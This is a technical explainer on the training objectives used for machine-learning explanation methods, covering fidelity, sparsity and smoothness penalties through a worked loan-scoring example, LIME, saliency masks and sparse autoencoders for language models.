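# Training objectives for explanation and attribution methods: sparsity, fidelity and smoothness

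## What is trained when an explanation is trained

Explanation methods in machine learning describe why a trained model produces its outputs. Many of them produce attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input feature or internal part of the model mattered to an output. Some methods calculate these numbers with a fixed procedure, while others find them by training. To train an explanation, a researcher defines a loss, a formula that scores each candidate explanation, and an optimiser searches for the candidate with the lowest score. The loss usually penalises an explanation for departing from the model (a lack of fidelity) and for using many features or parts (a lack of sparsity). Some losses also penalise giving related features different values (a lack of smoothness).

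### A loan model with five inputs

For example, a bank might score loan applications with a trained model whose inputs are income, years in the current job, card debt, car-loan debt and missed payments. An average applicant scores 60, and the bank lends to applicants who score at least 55. One applicant scores 51.5 and asks why.

The loan model is the explained model. The model the bank fits to answer the applicant is the explanation model, a term that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for any interpretable approximation of the original model. They noted that a simple enough model doesn't need one because it is its own best explanation. Many explanation models are additive, meaning that they add one number per feature to a starting value. For this applicant, the sum might be 60 + 2 (income) + 0.5 (years in job) − 4 (card debt) − 2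 (car-loan debt) − 5 (missed payments) = 51.5. The five numbers after the 60 are the attributions. Real networks are rarely additive, but the example assumes that this one is, so that the correct attributions are known.

An ablation removes a feature or part, or scales it down, to see what changes. The loan model can't run without a value for card debt, so removing the applicant's value means replacing it with another, called the baseline. With the average applicant's card debt as the baseline, the ablation raises the score from 51.5 to 55.5 and the bank lends. The choice of baseline is less obvious for images. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tried a constant colour, random noise and a blur. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, warn that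 black pixels can never show up as important when the baseline is all black.

A mask is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that specify how much of each feature or part to keep. At 1 the feature keeps its value, at 0 the baseline replaces it, and values in between blend the two. A mask can be the whole explanation. For example, it can mark the smallest region that must be deleted from a photograph of a dog to stop a classifier from recognising the dog.

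Explanations can also describe a network's internals. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's activations, the internal numbers at some layer, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry of its sparse code is called a latent, and the vector a latent adds to the sum is its decoder direction. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs as tools for discovery and cite latents from a small language model that correspond to Arabic text and to citations in scientific papers.

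### The general loss

Lenders in the United States already work under a version of the first two demands. In its official interpretation of the rule on credit denials, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, tells a creditor to disclose the principal reasons, and comments that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered. Written as a formula, with a term for smoothness added, the demands become

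loss(E) = fidelity error(E, f) + λ · sparsity penalty(E) + γ · smoothness penalty(E)

where f is the explained model, E the explanation, and λ and γ are weights, zero or larger, that the researcher chooses. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, state it more generally still, as a weighted sum of as many property losses as a user cares about. For the loan applicant, with φᵢ for the attribution of input i and tᵢ for the measured effect of ablating it, a simple version is

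Σ (φᵢ − tᵢ)² + λ Σ |φᵢ| + γ (φ_card − φ_car)²

The sum of absolute values is the L1 penalty. The last term links the two kinds of debt, on the assumption that they should matter similarly.

Without the fidelity error, the best explanation is a row of zeros, which is as sparse and smooth as possible. If the sparsity penalty is removed instead, the explanation can include every model input, and a mask can get the best score by deleting everything. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, use an L1 penalty on mask size for this reason.

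Besides making a picture easier to read, the smoothness penalty helps prevent masks that lower a classifier's score without showing what it relies on in ordinary photographs. Fong and Vedaldi found such masks when they optimised for a small mask that would stop an image classifier from recognising an object. One mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp marks in the sky but left the pole it was supposed to delete. Their remedy was a total-variation penalty, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, together with a coarse mask and random jitter. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that work by deleting features, also describes these devices as protection against adversarial solutions. The penalty is not sufficient by itself. The run that marked the sky used Fong and Vedaldi's standard penalty weights, but with a constant colour as the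 baseline instead of their standard blur.

Smoothness in this sense compares features within one explanation, whereas stability measures how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Despite its name, SmoothGrad is designed for stability. It averages a model's gradients over many noisy copies of the input, and in an image example from Tadesse and colleagues it did not improve smoothness across pixels.

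### Penalties as prior beliefs

Statisticians have a second reading of such a loss. Suppose that, before looking at the loan model, the bank believes most attributions are near zero and expresses the belief as a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|φ|/b). Suppose also that each measured effect t equals the true attribution plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². By Bayes' rule the most probable attributions are those that minimise

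Σ (φᵢ − tᵢ)² / 2σ² + Σ |φᵢ| / b

Multiplying through by 2σ² gives the squared error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 2σ²/b. A large λ therefore amounts to assuming that attributions are typically small or that the measurements are noisy. Similarly, a squared smoothness penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the difference between linked features.

Erion and colleagues adopt this reading and define their penalty as the logarithm of a prior distribution over attributions, up to sign. Tadesse and colleagues prove a version of it for squared penalties. They treat the model's gradient at each input as a noisy observation of a hidden explanation function, and show that as the number of inputs grows, the optimum of their loss approaches the most probable function under a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions).

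One weakness of this reading is that the loan model isn't noisy. The bank gets the same score however often it repeats a query. When the penalty stands for what a reader can use, such as four reasons at most, it is a preference rather than a prior, and no measurement of the model could refute it. In other cases the penalty does amount to a claim about the model, which can be false. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) works out what the usual SAE loss assumes about text. Because the loss adds up the sparsity penalty over the tokens of a passage (the word fragments that a language model processes), the implied prior treats the latents at each position as independent of those at every other, and as equally sparse throughout. The activations measured in two language models fit neither assumption. The number of dimensions needed to describe an activation rose steadily along the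 passage, and the preceding 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of an activation's variance.

The mismatch can persist even when the SAE reconstructs activations well. Lubana and colleagues prove that when activations lie on a smooth surface with at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, some neighbouring points must receive different sets of latents, even if the fidelity error is low. A researcher who interpreted those latents as separate concepts would be mistaking an effect of the SAE's prior for structure in the activations.

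### Where the loss appears

The simplest setting is an explanation fitted to one input. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model to the explained model's outputs around a single case. Fong and Vedaldi also fit a separate mask to each image, using 300 optimisation steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, writes their loss as the model's output after deletion, plus λ times the L1 size of the mask, plus a total-variation term. The output term is the class score itself, not a distance between two functions, and a low value means that the deletion removed something the classifier needed. Fong and Vedaldi also tried the reverse, looking for the smallest region that preserves the score when everything else is deleted. A later method in the taxonomy replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed area, which removes the need to tune λ.

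Optimising a new mask for every input is slow, so researchers sometimes train a single network, called an explainer, to produce a mask for any input. Training minimises the same loss, averaged over a dataset, and each explanation then takes a single pass through the network. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) trained a separate masking network for each of three image classifiers, using 250,000 images for each network. Phang and colleagues later found that training on only ten examples per class gave an error in locating objects within 0.7 points of their full method's. Their masking network takes the classifier's internal activations as input, which may be why so few examples suffice.

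Dictionaries of a network's internals are also trained as explanations. Peng and colleagues give the standard SAE loss as the squared distance between an activation vector and its reconstruction, plus λ times the L1 size of the latent code. This loss measures fidelity to the activations and does not include the model's output. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, 2025) adds a smoothness term that penalises decoder directions for putting different weights on neurons that tend to be active together. The term uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links of a graph. Another added term uses human labels to train the latents to predict whether a prompt is harmful. Parameter decomposition uses related losses to split a network's weights into components, only a few of which should matter on any given input.

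Finally, researchers can train the explained model itself so that its attributions have a desired form. Erion and colleagues penalize the attributions with a term they call an attribution prior. Their loss is the ordinary prediction error, which replaces the fidelity error, plus λ times this term. A fixed method recomputes the attributions as the model changes.

### Penalising the explanation and penalising the model

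That substitution changes what a low loss means, as the loan example shows. With λ = γ = 1, the attributions that minimise the loss are 1.5 for income, 0 for years in the job, −2.83 for card debt, −2.17 for car-loan debt and −4.5 for missed payments. This list is shorter than the true one and its two debts are closer together, but it is wrong about the loan model, which has not changed. An applicant who reads −2.83 will conclude that bringing her card debt down to the average would lift her score to about 54.3, short of the threshold. It would actually lift her score to 55.5, and she would get the loan.

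Suppose the bank instead applies the penalty to the loan model, retraining it until the two debts have more equal effects. If both effects come out at −3 for this applicant and everything else stays the same, an explanation that reports −3 and −3 is accurate. But the bank now has a different loan model. With average card debt, she would reach only 54.5, so she really would be refused. The bank would also treat other people with car loans differently.

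Erion and colleagues make the same point about images. Methods that smooth an attribution map after training leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and the smoothed map may no longer be faithful to it. The attribution prior avoids this, but it lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 0.93 to 0.85 at a penalty weight chosen to allow a loss of about that size. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on whether anyone was free to change the model, and an auditor who has to describe a system already in use is not free to do so.

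Some work penalises the model more directly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models with most of their weights held at zero, then pruned each model to the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still perform a given simple task. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from dense models with comparable training loss. This is evidence about the sparse models only. To explain an existing dense model, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. If the conversion is accurate, the sparse model becomes an explanation model of the dense one. Its sparsity is then again a penalty on an explanation, with the same risk of misdescribing the dense model.

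The same objective can also produce explanations of different things, depending on which classifiers are used in training. Phang and colleagues compared masking networks trained against one fixed classifier with others trained against a pool of classifiers that kept learning from masked images. With otherwise identical objectives, the changing pool cut the error in locating objects from 35.7% to 33.4%. But Phang and colleagues stress that the pool's masks show regions that some classifier could use, and may be inadequate for interpreting any particular one.

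### Training losses and evaluation metrics

An optimiser minimises a training loss while fitting an explanation, whereas an evaluation metric scores the explanation once it is finished. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines properties such as faithfulness as functions that take an explanation and return a number, and such a function can serve in either role. *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of these properties by Chen, Subhash and colleagues, gives the example of local infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the change in the model's output when the input is perturbed and the change that the explanation predicts. Some researchers use it to grade finished explanations, while LIME finds its weights by minimising it.

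The same measures are used both to grade explanations and to train them because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a network's output. A researcher who wants to grade explanations must therefore first define a good one, and if that definition is a formula with usable gradients, minimising it is the obvious next step. Metrics without usable gradients need a substitute during training. For example, the number of features in an explanation is easy to report but hard to optimise, so Fong and Vedaldi use a continuous mask with an L1 penalty instead of the more literal yes-or-no mask and plain count.

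An explanation method has an advantage over its rivals when it is scored with the formula it was trained on, but that advantage is weak evidence that its explanations are better. In one of Phang and colleagues' comparisons, the masking network trained to preserve a fixed classifier's prediction scored best on a measure called the Saliency Metric, which they attributed to the similarity between the measure and the training objective. The metric draws a box around the highlighted region, enlarges the contents, and combines the size of the box with the classifier's confidence in the right answer. Lower scores are better. Their table also includes a mask that keeps the central half of every image. It scored −0.09, better than every masking network they trained in that round of experiments, the best of which scored −0.03. The same central mask failed to locate the object in 68.1% of images, about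 twice the error rate of the best trained network.

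## Fidelity: closeness to what

The loan example compared each attribution with the measured effect of ablating that input, but most fidelity terms compare other things. LIME's loss compares the original model's outputs with those of a simple surrogate on altered copies of one input. The usual SAE loss compares reconstructed activations with the originals, while other SAE losses compare the network outputs that each produces. Parameter decomposition, covered in a later section, adds a term for closeness to the network's weights. An explanation can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

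### A surrogate fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each either present or absent. The parts are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in a photograph, where LIME greys out a patch to make it absent.

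LIME then makes altered copies of the input by keeping a random selection of the parts and dropping the rest. It runs the explained model f on each copy z and records the output. Each copy gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

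where z′ lists which parts are present in z. The first term is the fidelity error, a weighted sum of squared differences. The second measures complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses at most K parts and to infinity otherwise, which makes it a hard limit. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so LIME picks K of them with the Lasso (regression with an L1 penalty) and then finds their weights by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier, took about ten minutes.

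The distance weights affect what the explanation is faithful to. For example, suppose a second lender approves an applicant only if her income is high and she has no missed payments. Its model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An approved applicant meets both conditions, so there are four possible copies of her application, and the output is 0 for the three that lack at least one condition. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit is

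−0.25 + 0.5 (high income) + 0.5 (no missed payments)

If the weights fall so steeply that the copy with neither condition hardly counts, the best fit approaches

−1 + 1 (high income) + 1 (no missed payments)

The second fit reflects that the applicant would lose the loan if either condition alone failed. The first also averages in cases where one condition has already failed, so losing the other changes nothing. Each fit is the most faithful linear model for its own weights, but they give the applicant's income different importance. Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-weighted fitting uses the same weighted sum, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

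Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. The presence or absence of patches can't explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, because the sepia tone isn't confined to any one patch. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest showing the user the fidelity error on the altered copies, which gives some warning of this.

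### Average error and the region a reader relies on

LIME's fidelity error is an average over all the copies, but people tend to apply an explanation only to cases that match it. An applicant who learns that she got a loan because of her income and low debts will expect others with the same income and debts to get one too. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measure how often this expectation fails and call that rate the relevance error. In their example, the explanation cites an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. If the model refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

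An older method by LIME's inventors, Anchors, already used a similar idea. It adds conditions to a rule until a chosen share of the matching inputs get the same prediction. The rule can grow very long, however, since a rule that includes every feature of the input is always right. Koriche and colleagues fix the length instead. Their explanations are linear models w over features coded as −1 or +1, with at most k nonzero weights. The two errors are

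relevance error R = average of ¼ (f(z) − f(x))² over inputs z with w·z = w·x

fidelity error F = average of ¼ (w·z − f(z))² over all inputs z

The condition w·z = w·x restricts the first average to inputs for which the explanation gives the same value as for x. In both cases, each input z is a random neighbour of x, made by flipping some of x's features. The factor of ¼ makes the loss 1 when a predicted label of +1 should have been −1, or the reverse.

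Koriche and colleagues prove that minimising R is NP^PP-hard when f is a neural network, so no practical algorithm can be expected to do it exactly at scale. They minimise F instead, with the added constraint that w·x = f(x). This constraint, which they call anchoring, forces the explanation to reproduce the prediction it explains. For anchored explanations they prove that

R ≤ (1 + e^−c)^k · F

where c sets how tightly the neighbours cluster around x. The proof rests on the size of the region that the explanation picks out. A neighbour that keeps all k cited features always falls inside it, and at least a fraction (1 + e^−c)^−k of neighbours do so. With k = 5 and c = 1, each feature flips with probability 0.27 and the region holds at least 21% of the neighbours. If all the error fell there, a fidelity error of 0.10 could hide a relevance error of 0.48. The bound works in one direction only,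 since an explanation can be right inside its region and poor everywhere else.

They tested their methods against LIME on 16 public datasets, explaining a small neural network for each. Ten inputs per dataset gave 160 tasks, all with k = 5, c = 1 and 5,000 sampled neighbours. The table gives average errors on fresh neighbours for five of the datasets, where "anchored" is the result of their integer-programming solver.

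| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME often had the lower fidelity error, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. The median ratio was 1.3. On the cancer dataset, its relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error, above the bound of 4.8 for an anchored explanation.

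Koriche and colleagues attribute the reversal to anchoring. LIME can miss the prediction at x if that lowers its average error elsewhere, and it missed in all 160 tasks. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average miss ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on Nomao. LIME's advantage in fidelity tended to grow with the size of the miss (a correlation of 0.92). They conclude that an explanation can have a low average error and still fail on the inputs that share its cited features, which is where people rely on it. Even with 100,000 neighbours, LIME had a higher relevance error than their methods had with 100, on the four datasets where they varied the sample size.

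In these tests, researchers evaluated their own methods and ran LIME at its default settings. The results also varied widely between inputs. On Adult, for example, LIME's relevance error was 0.136 with a spread of 0.159. The consistency across datasets is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

Relevance error also depends only on which features an explanation cites, not on the weights it gives them, unless some of the weights cancel out. Otherwise, the inputs with w·z = w·x are those that share every cited feature with x. LIME's higher errors must therefore come mostly from selecting different features, and anchoring must help mostly by changing the selection. An applicant who wants to know which debt to pay off first also needs accurate weights, which only the fidelity error tests.

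### Activations or outputs

SAEs involve a similar choice between measures. Suppose the activation at some layer is (10, 1) and the rest of the network depends only on the second coordinate. The reconstruction (10, 0) has a squared error of 1, and the output is off by 1. The reconstruction (8, 1) has a squared error of 4, but the output is correct. The usual SAE loss is lower for (10, 0).

A tight limit on the number of active latents makes this worse. If the SAE can use only one latent, and its two decoder directions lie along the two axes, it can output either (10, 0), with a squared error of 1, or (0, 1), with a squared error of 100. Minimizing the error selects (10, 0), which discards the number that the network uses and keeps the one that has no effect on it.

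To measure the effect on the output, researchers substitute the reconstruction for the original activation and run the remaining layers. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes the combination as a proxy for the original model. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the usual way to compare two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

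Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is a token's probability in one distribution and q its probability in the other. The divergence is zero only if the two are identical. In the example, suppose the second coordinate is the log-odds of one word over another. The original activation gives the first word a probability of 73%. With (10, 0) this falls to 50%, a divergence of about 0.11. With (8, 1) it stays at 73%, and the divergence is zero.

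Another common measure is the change in the model's loss on real text when the SAE is inserted. The loss compares the model's predictions with the text, not with its original predictions, so the change can be negative. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, reports that inserting an SAE at some early layers lowered the loss. Such an SAE improves the model's predictions, but it also changes the model's behaviour, which a KL term would penalize.

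Papers use the same words for these different quantities. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses "faithfulness loss" for the KL divergence between outputs, and its training objective combines this loss with an L1 penalty on a mask. *Mind the Tail* (2026), which trains SAEs on an image model, uses "reconstruction fidelity" for squared error relative to the variance of the activations and "downstream fidelity" for KL divergence and lost accuracy. Readers can't compare two claims of faithfulness without knowing which quantity each refers to.

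The two measures also diverge in real networks. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random perturbations to activations in GPT-2, a small language model, and recorded the change in its loss. The size of a perturbation was only weakly correlated with its effect, which could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. The model's gradient predicted the effect better, especially for small perturbations and later layers. However, SAE errors are not random perturbations, so the experiment shows that squared error can mislead but not how much it does so in practice.

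### Training on the output

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) measured that drawback by changing the SAE's loss. Their end-to-end SAE minimises the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE, plus an L1 penalty on the latents. The loss has no term for reconstructing the activations that the SAE replaces, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

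In a comparison at the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, both kinds of SAE had dictionaries of 46,080 latents. The model's ordinary loss is 3.139. To keep the increase in loss to about 0.145, the standard SAE needed 69 active latents per token and the end-to-end SAE needed 27.5. When the two used equal numbers of active latents, the end-to-end SAE's increase in loss was less than 45% of the standard SAE's. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but doubling the standard SAE's training data or enlarging its dictionary did not noticeably narrow the gap.

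Part of this advantage is expected, because the increase in loss is closely related to the KL divergence that the end-to-end SAE minimises. Braun and colleagues discuss whether they are just optimising a metric. They argue that explanations ought to account for the network's performance, so it is reasonable to train for this directly.

They also raise a more serious objection, that an SAE could match the outputs by making the network compute them in a different way. To extend the two-coordinate example, suppose that the next layer computes two numbers, the second coordinate and max(0, first coordinate − 20), and that the output is their sum. The first coordinate is normally about 10, so the second number is normally zero and adds nothing to the output. But a reconstruction of (21, 0) would produce the correct output through the second number alone.

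| Reconstruction of (10, 1) | Squared error at this layer | Next layer's values (original: 1, 0) | Squared error at the next layer | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (8, 1) | 4 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (21, 0) | 122 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |

A loss computed only from the output is the same for (8, 1) and (21, 0). A researcher who read the latents behind (21, 0) would learn about a computation that the original network does not perform.

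Two of Braun and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens. At every later layer, the end-to-end SAE's activations were much further from the original activations than the standard SAE's were, even though the two SAEs had about the same effect on the loss. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different latents, whereas standard SAEs learned similar ones. If many different dictionaries produce the same outputs, matching the outputs is weak evidence that any one of them contains the network's own features.

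Their remedy is to add reconstruction terms at the later layers. The full loss becomes

KL divergence + φ · (L1 size of the code) + β/(L − l) · Σ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

where l is the SAE's layer, L is the number of layers, and the sum runs over the layers between the SAE and the output. The vectors aₖ and âₖ are the activations at layer k without and with the SAE. In the table, this extra term would penalise (21, 0) but not (8, 1). There is still no term at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE remains free to drop whatever the later layers ignore.

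The remedy mostly worked. The new SAE used 37 latents per token and increased the loss by 0.125. Its reconstruction errors in the later layers were very close to the standard SAE's, and it learned similar latents from different starting points. Only about 15,000 of its latents were ever active, compared with 26,000 for the standard SAE. Braun and colleagues also asked a language model to describe a sample of latents and scored how well the descriptions predicted when each latent was active. They found no difference in scores between the two SAEs at similar sparsity.

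The extra terms bring back some of the original problem. Each layer of GPT-2 adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream, so information can persist through many layers without being used. If the next layer in the example also passed along the first coordinate, the reconstruction (8, 1) would have its squared error of 4 there too. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their later-layer terms may lead the SAE to learn less important features. The weight β sets the balance between this risk and the risk of a false route.

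### Using gradients to choose latents

Olmo and colleagues take the output into account without putting it in the loss. They start from the TopK SAE, which computes a value zᵢ for every latent and keeps only the k largest. Their gradient SAE keeps the k latents with the largest values of

zᵢ (1 + β |dᵢ · ∇L|)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and ∇L is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activation. The product of zᵢ and the slope |dᵢ · ∇L| estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. The SAE still trains on squared error, but it has to reconstruct the activation from latents that the model's output is sensitive to.

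In the two-coordinate example with k = 1, a TopK SAE compares 10 with 1 and keeps the first latent. If the slope is 0 along the first direction and 1 along the second, a gradient SAE compares 10 with 1 + β and keeps the second latent whenever β is above 9. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, but the average slopes they report are only around 0.00002 to 0.00003, so the added term is about 2 or 3.

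On GPT-2 small, the Gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE at the same sparsity and increased the model's loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of its latents were dead (no longer activating), compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. The largest difference was in steering, or adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations to push the model's output. The researchers looked at the tokens each direction pointed towards most strongly. On average, Gradient SAE latents raised the probability of those tokens more than five times as much as TopK latents did, and they had less effect on other tokens.

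The steering test favours the gradient SAE to some extent, because its selection rule is already weighted towards directions that affect the output. Olmo and colleagues reply that the gradient SAE's strongest latents had no more effect than TopK's. Its average effect was higher because fewer of its latents had no effect.

Three human raters, who did not know which SAE each latent came from, judged gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable and end-to-end latents slightly less so. Olmo and colleagues also cite a hypothesis that end-to-end SAEs succeed by using activations outside the model's normal range, as (21, 0) does in the example. A gradient SAE is less able to do this because its loss still compares the reconstruction with the original activation. But the paper has no results for end-to-end SAEs with later-layer terms, so it does not show which remedy works better.

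A gradient measures the slope at only one point, and Olmo and colleagues note that a model may respond little to small changes in an activation yet strongly to a larger one. A gradient SAE also needs a backward pass through the language model each time it computes a code, even after training.

### Readouts fitted afterwards

Researchers often use activations in a way that involves neither the squared error nor the model's own output. They train a linear probe, a small linear model that predicts some property of the text from the activations. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, asks whether a probe trained on an SAE's reconstructions would make the same predictions as one trained on the original activations. For a table of activations X and a target y, the distortion is

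‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

where K_X y denotes the predictions of the best probe on X, with a penalty on large weights, and X̂ is the table of reconstructions. Deshpande proves that two SAEs can have the same squared error and the same sparsity but preserve different targets.

This measure reduces the advantage of large directions. In a simplified setting without sparse codes, dropping a direction of size s adds s² to the squared error but (s²/(s² + r))² to the distortion averaged over all targets, where r is the strength of the penalty. With r = 1, dropping directions of size 10 and 1 would add 100 and 1 to the squared error, but 0.98 and 0.25 to the distortion. Dropping the large direction still adds more distortion. To reverse the order, a researcher would have to give targets that depend on the small direction about four times as much weight.

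Deshpande keeps the squared error and adds the distortion to it, because a new probe can adapt to changes that the original network cannot. If the two coordinates of every activation were swapped, so that (10, 1) became (1, 10), a new probe would learn to read the other coordinate and do just as well, but the rest of the network would still read the second coordinate and get 10 instead of 1.

In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2 small, the added term reduced distortion by 10.6% to 11.4% with no increase in squared error, though about a third of randomly chosen targets did not clearly benefit. The other kinds of fidelity did not improve. On ordinary text, the average KL divergence from the original outputs passed a test for being no worse than the standard SAE's, but the new SAEs did worse on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the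 right person's name.

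## Sparsity: what each penalty rewards

The sparsity term in a loss keeps explanations short. Researchers define sparsity in several ways, and the definition affects both how many features an explanation contains and which ones.

### Measures of sparsity

L0 is the number of entries in a list that are not zero, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. Lp, with p between 0 and 1, is the sum of |zᵢ|^p. It equals L1 at p = 1 and approaches L0 as p approaches 0. A fixed budget, or TopK, is a rule rather than a penalty: only the k largest entries stay non-zero. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is

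G = Σᵢ Σⱼ | |zᵢ| − |zⱼ| | / (2n Σᵢ |zᵢ|)

where n is the length of the list. It is 0 when all the entries have the same size and 1 − 1/n when only one of them is non-zero. A higher value means a sparser list, so a loss has to subtract it.

The table applies these measures to the loan applicant's attributions (2, 0.5, −4, −2 and −5), to the same values doubled, and to a list that keeps only the −4 and −5.

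| Measure | Attributions | Doubled | Two largest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| L1 | 13.5 | 27 | 9 |
| Lp with p = ½ | 7.77 | 10.99 | 4.24 |
| Gini | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

L1 and Lp depend on scale, so they would rise if the bank doubled its scoring scale. L0 and the Gini coefficient would not change, and TopK would keep the same entries.

The measures also differ in whether an optimiser can use their gradients. L0 has no useful gradient, because a small change to a non-zero entry leaves the count the same. L1 has a gradient of constant size everywhere except at zero. The gradient of Lp grows without limit near zero, which makes it hard for an entry to leave zero. The Gini coefficient is differentiable except where entries are zero or tied in size, and it is undefined for a list of zeros. With TopK, gradients reach the entries it keeps but not the choice of which to keep.

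A low L1 doesn't guarantee a short explanation. A weight of 4 on one feature gives an L1 of 4, while a weight of 0.02 on each of 100 features gives an L1 of 2. Spreading the same total weight over even more features would leave the L1 at 2. The fidelity error usually rules this out, because such small weights no longer match the model. But an SAE could halve every entry of its code and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the L1 without changing the reconstruction or switching off any latents. To prevent this, SAE designers often fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. The Gini coefficient can also be high when no entry is zero. The list (100, 1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.76, close to the maximum of 0.8 for five entries.

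### Shrinkage

Suppose an activation is a times a decoder direction of length 1, and the SAE has to choose a value z for that latent. With an L1 penalty the loss is

(a − z)² + λ|z|

For positive z, the slope is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. With a = 2 and λ = 1, the minimum is at z = 1.5, even though z = 2 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. This effect, called shrinkage, also caused some of the errors in the loan example, where an L1 penalty reduced the effect of income from 2 to 1.5.

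An L0 penalty adds the same amount, λ, to the loss for any non-zero value of z. The best non-zero value is therefore a, which gives a total loss of λ, while zero gives a loss of a². The latent keeps its full value if a² is greater than λ and is zero otherwise. The table compares the best values of z when λ = 1.

| True size a | L1 penalty | Lp penalty, p = ½ | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
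| 2 | 1.5 | 1.81 | 2 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 19.94 | 20 |

Several SAE designs proposed in 2024 reduce shrinkage. The gated SAE, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, calculates whether a latent is active separately from how large it is, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first calculation. Their later JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold. Values above the threshold stay as they are and all others become zero, as with the L0 penalty in the table. TopK SAEs have no penalty on size, so nothing pushes the values they keep towards zero.

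JumpReLU SAEs usually train with an L0 penalty. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that both this penalty and the activation function are flat with respect to the threshold almost everywhere, so they provide no slope for training it. Like the original design, theirs uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope for values within a narrow band around the threshold. The width of the band is another setting that affects training. In their SAEs for a small Qwen3 language model, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained but generally brought the model's loss closer to its original value.

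TopK has a different drawback. It gives every input the same number of latents, whether the input is simple or complex. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest B × K values across a batch of B inputs. The average is still K latents per input, but some inputs can use more than others.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Even without shrinkage, an SAE's latents may not correspond to the features a researcher wants to find. In feature splitting, a small SAE might have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. This can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, which a researcher can easily recognise and combine.

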